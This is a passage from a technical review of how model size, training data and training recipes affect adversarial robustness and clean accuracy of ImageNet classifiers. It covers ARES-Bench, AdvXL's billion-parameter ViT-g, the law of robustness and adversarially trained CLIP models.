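
They also found that batch statistics and stored statistics differed at the end of adversarial training. Training with the stored statistics for the last ten epochs raised ResNet-152's robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%, a larger gain than they got by increasing the depth from 152 to 338 layers. These effects may be specific to large perturbations. At ε = 8, a network with ordinary batch normalization stayed robust when they trained it on the mixture.

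### The cost at different sizes

Later ImageNet studies mostly use ε = 4/255, a quarter of that budget. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared 55 models in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. The benchmark includes normally and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures, so the difference in their clean accuracy shows how much adversarial training reduces it. They used three-step PGD for adversarial training, measured clean accuracy on all 50,000 validation images and ran AutoAttack on 1,000.

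In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained two of the same families, the vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt (a ResNet modernized with ideas from transformers). They used two attack steps in training and tested the models on 5,000 images. The benchmark also covers Swin, a transformer that shrinks its feature maps in stages as a convolutional network does. T, S, M, B and L stand for tiny, small, medium, base and large. The rows from Singh and colleagues are for models adversarially trained for 50 epochs.

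| Study | Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean-accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 25M | 66.1% | 34.1% | 9.8 points |
| | ResNet-101 | 45M | 70.4% | 42.2% | 6.9 points |
| | ResNet-152 | 60M | 72.4% | 46.7% | 5.8 points |
| | Wide ResNet-50 | 69M | 70.1% | 39.3% | 11.4 points |
| | ViT-S | 22M | 70.2% | 43.7% | 4.2 points |
| | ViT-B | 87M | 73.4% | 49.7% | 2.4 points |
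| | ConvNeXt-S | 50M | 76.1% | 54.3% | 7.1 points |
| | ConvNeXt-B | 89M | 77.1% | 56.8% | 6.7 points |
| | ConvNeXt-L | 198M | 78.1% | 60.1% | 6.2 points |
| | Swin-S | 50M | 75.8% | 55.6% | 7.4 points |
| | Swin-B | 88M | 76.8% | 57.3% | 6.6 points |
| | Swin-L | 197M | 78.7% | 62.3% | no twin |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-S | 22M | 65.2% | 39.2% | not given |
| | ViT-M | 39M | 71.7% | 47.2% | not given |
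| | ViT-B | 87M | 73.3% | 50.0% | not given |
| | ConvNeXt-T | 29M | 71.0% | 46.5% | not given |
| | ConvNeXt-S | 50M | 74.1% | 52.3% | not given |
| | ConvNeXt-B | 89M | 75.6% | 54.3% | not given |

Excluding the Wide ResNet-50, larger models in every family had higher clean and robust accuracy, and they lost less clean accuracy to adversarial training wherever that loss can be calculated. The gap between clean and robust accuracy also narrowed. On the 1,000 attacked images, it fell from 32.9 points for ResNet-50 to 25.7 for ResNet-152, and from 23.0 for ConvNeXt-S to 18.7 for ConvNeXt-L. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues had found that larger models lost less clean accuracy to adversarial training but had a wider gap.

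The loss in accuracy shrank much more in some model families than in others. Among the ResNets, it shrank by 4 points with 2.4 times the parameters. Among the ConvNeXts, it shrank by 0.9 points with four times the parameters, and more than 6 points remained. If each further doubling of the ConvNeXts' parameters reduced the loss by the same amount, eliminating it would take about fourteen more doublings, to between two and three trillion parameters. This extrapolation is not a serious forecast, but it shows how little increasing the model's size reduced the remaining loss in this range.

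The perturbation budget mattered more than either trend. ResNet-152 lost 5.8 points at ε = 4/255 and 16.8 points in Xie and Yuille's experiments at 16/255, although the two groups' training methods also differed. The groups' robust accuracies are not comparable. An earlier ResNet-152 with added denoising layers, trained at 16/255, had only 41.0% accuracy when Liu, Dong and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 4/255. Xie and Yuille's plain ResNet-152 had scored about the same under a targeted attack at 16/255.

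### How good are the twins?

An estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training is only as reliable as the normally trained network used for comparison, and Liu, Dong and colleagues collected most of these networks from other researchers. The Wide ResNet-50 seems to lose the most accuracy, but the normally trained version scores 81.5%, over three points more than the normally trained ResNet-152, most likely because it was trained with a newer recipe.

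The ViTs have the opposite problem. The robust ViT-B loses only 2.4 points of accuracy because it is compared with a normally trained ViT-B that reaches just 75.8%. The same architecture reaches 83.6% in the benchmark when it first learns to fill in hidden parts of images and then trains on the labels. Compared with that network, the same robust ViT-B loses 10.2 points.

Swin-L has no normally trained version limited to ImageNet-1K. Liu, Dong and colleagues also suggest in their conclusion that they started some larger networks from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images. This probably explains little of Swin-L's lead, because when they started Swin-B from ImageNet-21K weights, its AutoAttack accuracy changed by only 0.1 points and its clean accuracy by 0.9.

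Singh and colleagues give less direct evidence of how much accuracy networks lose when made robust, but their set of networks is more uniform. They first trained seven networks normally, and these scored between 79.2% and 82.6%, so ConvNeXt-B can have been at most 3.4 points ahead of ConvNeXt-T at that stage. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, it was 6.2 points ahead, so it must have lost at least 2.8 points less. (These versions have a modified first stage, so their figures differ slightly from those in the table.) With longer adversarial training, the lead shrank to 3.2 points, which is too small to show that the larger network lost less. Some of the smaller network's extra loss at 50 epochs may have come from stopping adversarial training too early.

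### Larger networks or longer training

Singh and colleagues also show how much a network can improve at constant size. ConvNeXt-T started at 64.0% clean and 37.1% robust accuracy, with random initial weights, simple cropping of the images and 50 epochs of adversarial training. They then changed the recipe one step at a time:

| Training of ConvNeXt-T | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, simple cropping, 50 epochs | 64.0% | 37.1% |
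| Start from a normally trained network | 69.4% | 41.6% |
| Add heavy augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| Train for 300 epochs | 72.4% | 48.6% |

Together these changes raised clean accuracy by 8.4 points and robust accuracy by 11.5 points. In the table comparing model sizes, tripling the parameters from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points and robust accuracy by 7.8 points.

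The first change helped even though the normally trained network had seen only the same 1.28 million images, and starting from ImageNet-21K weights brought no consistent further gain. The benefit therefore came from the starting point. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues offer a reason why the starting point should matter. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, they bound the change in the gradient of the adversarial loss by

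$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants measure how quickly the gradient changes with the weights (L_θθ) and with the image (L_θx). As the two sets of weights approach each other, only the first term vanishes. A tiny weight update can change which perturbation is worst for an image, which can make the gradient jump. Larger perturbation budgets allow larger jumps, so training from random weights becomes harder. Starting from a network that already classifies clean images well avoids the most difficult early stage.

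Training a smaller model for longer, though, was less effective than using a larger one. ConvNeXt-S takes about twice as much computation per image as ConvNeXt-T. After 50 epochs, it had 74.1% clean and 52.3% robust accuracy, compared with 72.4% and 48.6% for ConvNeXt-T after 300 epochs. ViT-M at 50 epochs likewise beat ViT-S at 300, by 2.5 points on clean images and 3.2 under attack. On CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images, longer training had been slightly better than a larger transformer for about the same compute. The ImageNet comparison is more favourable to the capacity explanation, and it holds the training images fixed.

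Larger networks also lost slightly less clean accuracy when the perturbation budget grew. Singh and colleagues trained some of their networks for 25 more epochs at ε = 8/255, which lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points for ConvNeXt-T and 3.6 points for the larger ConvNeXt-B.

Liu, Dong and colleagues found a similar mixture of effects in Swin. Without augmentation or other refinements, Swin-S had 73.9% clean and 48.7% robust accuracy on their 1,000 images. Random distortions of the training images added 0.6 points of clean accuracy and 1.0 of robust accuracy. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, added another 1.9 and 5.2. With the full recipe, Swin-S reached 76.6% and 55.6%. Moving from Swin-S to Swin-B added 1.7 points of robust accuracy but no clean accuracy on that sample, and moving from Swin-B to Swin-L added 3.1 points of clean accuracy and 5.0 of robust accuracy.

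### What a new architecture adds

ConvNeXt-S is smaller than ResNet-152 but 7.6 points more robust in the benchmark, a larger gain than ConvNeXt-S gets from quadrupling its parameters. Reznik and colleagues, who reran four of the benchmark's robust networks and reproduced their accuracies, point out that the training recipes also differed. The ResNets trained for 95 epochs with an older optimizer and the other families for 300 epochs with a newer one, so the architecture should not be credited with the whole difference.

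Comparisons of ViT-S with ResNet-50, which is close in size, show how much this matters. In the benchmark, ViT-S has 9.6 points more robust accuracy. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for training robust vision models, reports that ViT-S has 4.3 points more robust accuracy and 1.3 points more clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues matched the training of the two networks in 2021. In the figures that Singh and colleagues list for that comparison, ViT-S has 1.0 point more robust accuracy and 0.8 points less clean accuracy.

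Changing a network's first few layers can help as much as changing its architecture. These layers, called the stem, turn pixels into the features that the rest of the network processes. A standard ViT cuts the image into separate squares of 16 × 16 pixels and converts each square in one step. Singh and colleagues replaced this stem with four small convolutions that shrink the image gradually. In ViT-S, the new stem added 3.3% to the parameters and, after 300 epochs, raised clean accuracy from 69.2% to 72.5% and robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1%, which nearly closed the gap with ConvNeXt-T.

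ConvNeXt already uses smaller squares of 4 × 4 pixels, and a convolutional stem improved ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by only 0.3 points on clean images and 0.9 under attack. The stem helped far more against ℓ2 attacks of length 2, which were not used to train any of these networks, raising ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4%. ConvNeXt-B, with three times as many parameters, the same kind of stem and slightly shorter training, reached only 49.1% under these attacks.

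The two groups draw conflicting conclusions from the modern architectures. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, which does not use attention, was almost as robust as Swin. They credited features the two architectures share, including the division of the image into patches, but did not test those features individually. When Singh and colleagues removed the division into patches, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks rose or stayed about the same.

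## A billion-parameter vision transformer trained on web-scale data

Adversarially trained ImageNet networks had been limited to about 200 million parameters and 1.28 million images, largely because the attack steps require so much computation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvXL, a method that reduced this computation enough for them to train a network with one billion parameters on more than a billion images.

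### Small images and weak attacks first

A vision transformer's computation grows with the number of patches in the image. With 16 × 16 pixel patches, a 224 × 224 image has 196 patches. Shrinking the image to 112 × 112 leaves 49 patches and cuts the computation to about a quarter. AdvXL trains the network in a long first stage on shrunken images under a single-step gradient attack, then in a short second stage on full-size images under three-step PGD.

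Wang, Li and colleagues tested each saving on ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-1K:

| Recipe | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| AdvXL | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Full-size images in the first stage | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Three attack steps in the first stage | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| Three quarters of the patches hidden at random, instead of shrinking | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| No second stage | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Shrinking the images lowers robust accuracy by two points, but using the weak attack does not lower it. The latter is surprising because the one-step training of Kurakin and colleagues left their networks with almost no resistance to iterative attacks. The second stage makes up for the weak start. It takes about 60% as much computation as the first, and using that computation to extend the first stage instead gave much worse results. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training their largest network with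 full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

### Captions in place of class labels

Images from the web come with captions, not with one of 1,000 class labels. DataComp-1B, the largest dataset in the study, has about 1.3 billion images with captions, filtered from 12.8 billion candidates. To learn from them, AdvXL borrows half of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, with similar vectors for a picture and its caption. The text network stays frozen, and only the image network trains. For a batch of n pairs, the loss is

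$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau}}\right)$$

where hᴵ and hᵀ are the vectors of the images and captions, scaled to length 1, and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right image for a caption, and the second is the probability of picking the right caption for an image. The attacker alters the pixels to raise this loss, which pushes the image's vector away from its own caption and towards the captions of other images. A class name is also a text, so the text network can supply the weights of an ordinary classifier. Its size hardly matters, since three text networks of different sizes gave results within 0.1 points of one another.

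### The ImageNet result

The largest network, ViT-g, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, which is 11.4 points above the previous record. The table also gives accuracy under two kinds of attack that AdvXL did not train against. The ℓ2 attacks limit the Euclidean length of the change to 2, and the ℓ1 attacks limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes to 75.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
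|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 197M | 78.9% | 59.6% | not given | not given |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 198M | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-H | about 630M | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 1,013M | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

(The paper lists ViT-H at 304 million parameters, which is the size of the smaller ViT-L and looks like a misprint.)

On the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is 12.9 points for ViT-g and 19.3 for Swin-L. Swin-L scored 62.3% on the smaller sample that Liu, Dong and colleagues used, so ViT-g's lead depends somewhat on the choice of images. Training ViT-g took about 12 times as much computation as training Swin-L.

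Image size probably explains a little of the lead. The ConvNeXt-L in the table gained 1.7 points under ℓ∞ attacks and 9.2 under ℓ2 attacks when tested on 320 × 320 images instead of 224 × 224. Both AdvXL networks in the table finished training with a brief stage at 336 × 336. ViT-H scored 68.2% under 20-step PGD before that stage and 69.8% under AutoAttack, a stronger test, after it.

Wang, Li and colleagues report no normally trained ViT-g, so we can't tell how much clean accuracy the model lost to adversarial training. The nearest comparison is the stronger normally trained ViT-B in the benchmark by Liu, Dong and colleagues, which reaches 83.6% with about a twelfth of the parameters. A normally trained ViT-g with access to a billion images would almost certainly beat that, so adversarial training probably still reduces clean accuracy at this scale.

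### More parameters or more images

ViT-g differs from Swin-L in architecture, number of parameters, training data and length of training. Smaller AdvXL runs separate the effects of some of these differences. ViT-L has about 3.5 times as many parameters as ViT-B, and ViT-H has about seven times as many as ViT-B. "Views" is the total number of times the network trains on an image in the first stage, including repeats.

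| What grew | Comparison | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ViT-B → ViT-L, ImageNet-1K | 73.0% → 74.8% | 52.5% → 54.7% |
| Network | ViT-L → ViT-H, ImageNet-1K | 74.8% → 76.5% | 54.7% → 54.9% |
| Network | ViT-L → ViT-H, ImageNet-21K | 77.2% → 79.0% | 58.3% → 60.5% |
| Data | ViT-L, ImageNet-1K → ImageNet-21K, same number of views | 74.8% → 75.8% | 54.7% → 56.1% |
| Training length | ViT-L, ImageNet-21K, 256 → 789 million views | 75.8% → 77.2% | 56.1% → 58.3% |
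| Data and length | ViT-L, ImageNet-21K → LAION-400M, 2.56 billion views | 77.2% → 80.5% | 58.3% → 62.2% |
| Data and length | ViT-H, ImageNet-21K → DataComp-1B, 5.12 billion views | 79.0% → 83.3% | 60.5% → 68.2% |

ViT-H is larger than ViT-L, but it also trained with two attack steps in the first stage instead of one. The extra step is unlikely to explain ViT-H's gains, because in tests on ViT-B it added only 0.1 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

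On ImageNet-1K, enlarging the network from ViT-B to ViT-H added 3.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 of robust accuracy. Training ViT-H on DataComp-1B instead, with 20 times as many views, added another 6.8 points of clean accuracy and 13.3 of robust accuracy. Most of the improvement in robustness therefore came from the data and the longer training that the data made worthwhile. Wang, Li and colleagues had found diminishing gains from training ViT-L for longer on ImageNet-1K. The gap between clean and robust accuracy was 20.5 points for ViT-B, 20.1 for ViT-L and 21.6 for ViT-H on ImageNet-1K, but fell to 15.1 for ViT-H on DataComp-1B.

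Extra parameters helped more when there were more images. Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H added 0.2 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet-1K and 2.2 on ImageNet-21K, which matches what Debenedetti and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 when they added synthetic images. But the gain was modest even at the largest scale. ViT-g has 1.6 times as many parameters as ViT-H and trained on the same data for the same number of views, yet its AutoAttack accuracy was only 1.2 points higher and its clean accuracy did not improve.

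Bubeck and Sellke cite earlier experiments as showing that increasing network size improves robustness far more than clean accuracy. The AdvXL runs don't follow that pattern consistently. On ImageNet-1K, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H improved clean accuracy much more than robustness, while at the largest scale robustness improved more.

Which architecture was more robust also depended on scale. ConvNeXt-B was 1.7 points more robust than ViT-B on ImageNet-1K, but ViT-L was 3.7 points more robust than ConvNeXt-L when LAION-400M was added. ConvNeXt-L has about a third fewer parameters than ViT-L, so size may explain some of the reversal.

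### The ten-billion-parameter estimate

Bubeck and Sellke estimated from the law of robustness that good robust ImageNet models need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. ViT-g, which has 10⁹, allows a partial check on the law. The fact that the largest network was also the most robust doesn't support the law, nor does its reaching 71% with a tenth of the estimated minimum refute it.

The estimated parameter requirement is proportional to the number of training images. For the 1.3 billion images of DataComp-1B, it is 0.9 to 9 trillion parameters, using the effective dimensions of about 700 to 7,000 that Bubeck and Sellke assumed. ViT-g has about 0.8 parameters per image, fewer than even the classical rule of one per example requires. Moving ViT-H from ImageNet-1K to DataComp-1B left it about a thousand times further below the estimated requirement, yet its robust accuracy rose by 13.3 points.

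This is consistent with the law, which restricts only networks that fit their training labels more closely than the noise level. ViT-g was trained on each web image about four times over 5.12 billion views, with a new adversarial perturbation each time. Web captions are also noisy, and many would fit several images in a batch equally well. A network trained this way has little opportunity to memorize individual pairs, and it doesn't need to fit them all to do well on new images. It can be smooth for the same reason as a network whose training is stopped early. The published results are test accuracies, so they don't establish whether ViT-g's training error ever fell below the noise level.

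ViT-g's training data also included ImageNet-1K. ViT-g has about 790 parameters for each ImageNet-1K image, which puts its size just inside the required range for that dataset, 0.9 to 9 billion parameters. The network is therefore either large enough or thousands of times too small, depending on which images count towards n.

The dimension is no easier to determine. Bubeck and Sellke point out that isoperimetry depends on both the dimension and the size of the surface on which the images lie. A sphere of dimension d and radius r behaves like a unit sphere of dimension d/r². If photographs had a dimension of 40, the low estimate from Pope and colleagues, but lay on a sphere of radius 0.1, their effective dimension would be 4,000, which is within the range that Bubeck and Sellke assumed. They don't give a value of r for photographs.

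The prediction also does not specify what accuracy counts as "good", so 71% could count as success or as the shortfall the law predicts. A proper test would train networks of several sizes on one fixed set of images until each fitted the labels below the noise level, and then measure how steep each network was. The AdvXL runs on ImageNet-1K are the closest to this design, but they stop at ViT-H and do not report steepness.

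### Robust CLIP models and the current record

ViT-g's 71.0% appears to be the highest AutoAttack accuracy yet published for ImageNet at ε = 4/255. RobustBench is a poor guide to this record, since none of the 24 top-ranked ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues took from its leaderboard in February 2025 was an AdvXL network. ViT-g also still seems to be the largest adversarially trained image classifier. LipNeXt is larger but relies on a built-in Lipschitz bound rather than adversarial training.

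Later work on the same web data has focused on breadth instead of size. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start. They again froze the text network and trained the image network, a ViT-H, on DataComp-1B. Over three stages they enlarged the images from 112 × 112 to 336 × 336 pixels and raised the number of attack steps from two to four. In the last stage they also doubled the perturbation budget to 8/255. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs.

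The result is a zero-shot classifier, which picks the class name that best matches an image without having been trained on the dataset's labels. The table compares it with OpenAI's normally trained CLIP-L, a smaller network, and with CLIP-L after adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet by two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE. Stanford Cars contains photographs of car models, and EuroSAT contains satellite images. Robust accuracy is measured at ε = 4/255, under two strong versions of PGD on 1,000 images per dataset.

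| Network | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Cars, clean | Cars, robust | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L, normal training | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% | 61.4% | 0% |
| CLIP-L with TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% | 22.5% | 6.5% |
| CLIP-L with FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% | 18.2% | 11.1% |
| ΔCLIP-H | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

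On ImageNet, ΔCLIP is only 1.8 points less accurate on clean images than OpenAI's normally trained CLIP-L. This gap probably understates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because ΔCLIP has a larger network and about three times as many training images, both of which should have put it ahead. The result also depends heavily on the comparison model. ΔCLIP beats another normally trained CLIP-L, from the OpenCLIP project, which reaches 72.8% on ImageNet and 89.6% on Cars. That suggests ΔCLIP's large lead over OpenAI's model on Cars comes mostly from the training data. On EuroSAT, ΔCLIP is more than 20 points behind both normally trained models and has hardly any robustness.

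Fine-tuning on ImageNet gave much less robustness than ΔCLIP's training, especially on other datasets. Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a narrow set of images. Their comparison changes the network's size, the data and the length of adversarial training together, so it does not isolate the effect of size.

They also built ΔCLIP into LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. On a standard set of questions, it scored 74.8% with clean images and 59.6% under attack, compared with 71.5% and 0.3% for LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP. Training the question-answering on attacked images too raised the score under attack to 64.9%. The model collapsed when they did the same training with an ordinary CLIP. Singh and colleagues had found that adversarial training works better from an accurate starting point, but in this case it also had to be robust.

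### Thirty-six models under changes that nobody optimized

A much stronger effect of size appears in a study of networks that mostly had no defence at all. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, none of them listed as adversarially trained. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong once the image has changed. Ten times the parameters went with a success rate 13.4 points lower, and ten times the training images with one 3.2 points lower. Because larger models usually had more data, they also fitted the two together:

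$$\mathrm{ASR}=137.67-12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})-0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images})$$

This attributes nearly everything to size, whereas the AdvXL runs credited data with most of the gain.

The attacks are the main explanation. Zimmerli and colleagues covered images with semi-transparent patterns of circles and polygons, shifted their colours and brightness at random, and moved objects onto black or noisy backgrounds. They also used two existing collections, one with blur, noise and weather effects and one with paintings, sketches and other renditions. These changes can be large and easy to see, but they are not worst-case perturbations, because they are not tailored to the model under test as PGD and AutoAttack perturbations are. A model can do well against untailored changes and fail completely against tailored ones. The contrastive models in the study, which include OpenAI's CLIP-L,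 had an average attack success rate of 27.9%. In the tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, a version of CLIP-L for larger images got every attacked ImageNet image wrong at ε = 4/255.

The AdvXL figures can be put on the same scale by dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy and subtracting the result from 1. Under PGD, the attack success rate on ImageNet-1K was 28.1% for ViT-B and 28.2% for ViT-H, so having seven times the parameters did not lower the rate. Zimmerli and colleagues' slope would have predicted a fall of about 11 points. The rate was 18.1% for ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B.

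The slope is only a rough guide to how enlarging a network would affect its robustness, even against the kind of attack tested. The 36 models differ in architecture and training method, and the parameter counts for the CLIP models include text networks that never process an image. Among four CLIP-L models with 428 million parameters each but different training data, the attack success rate ranged from 18.5% to 27.1%. Training on more images did not reliably improve robustness, which may be why the joint fit gives the amount of data so little weight. DINOv2-G, the most robust of the 36 with an attack success rate of 10.3%, learned from 142 million carefully selected images, while some less robust models learned from 22 billion.

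Training on the attack could matter more than a tenfold increase in size. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on images with polygon masks over half of them. On two masks with unfamiliar shapes, the attack success rate was below 16% for the fine-tuned networks, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the ordinary one. The fine-tuned networks' clean accuracy was still between 75% and 77%. The protection carried over to new shapes and rotations but not to masks in new colours. They leave gradient-based attacks on the 36 models to future work.
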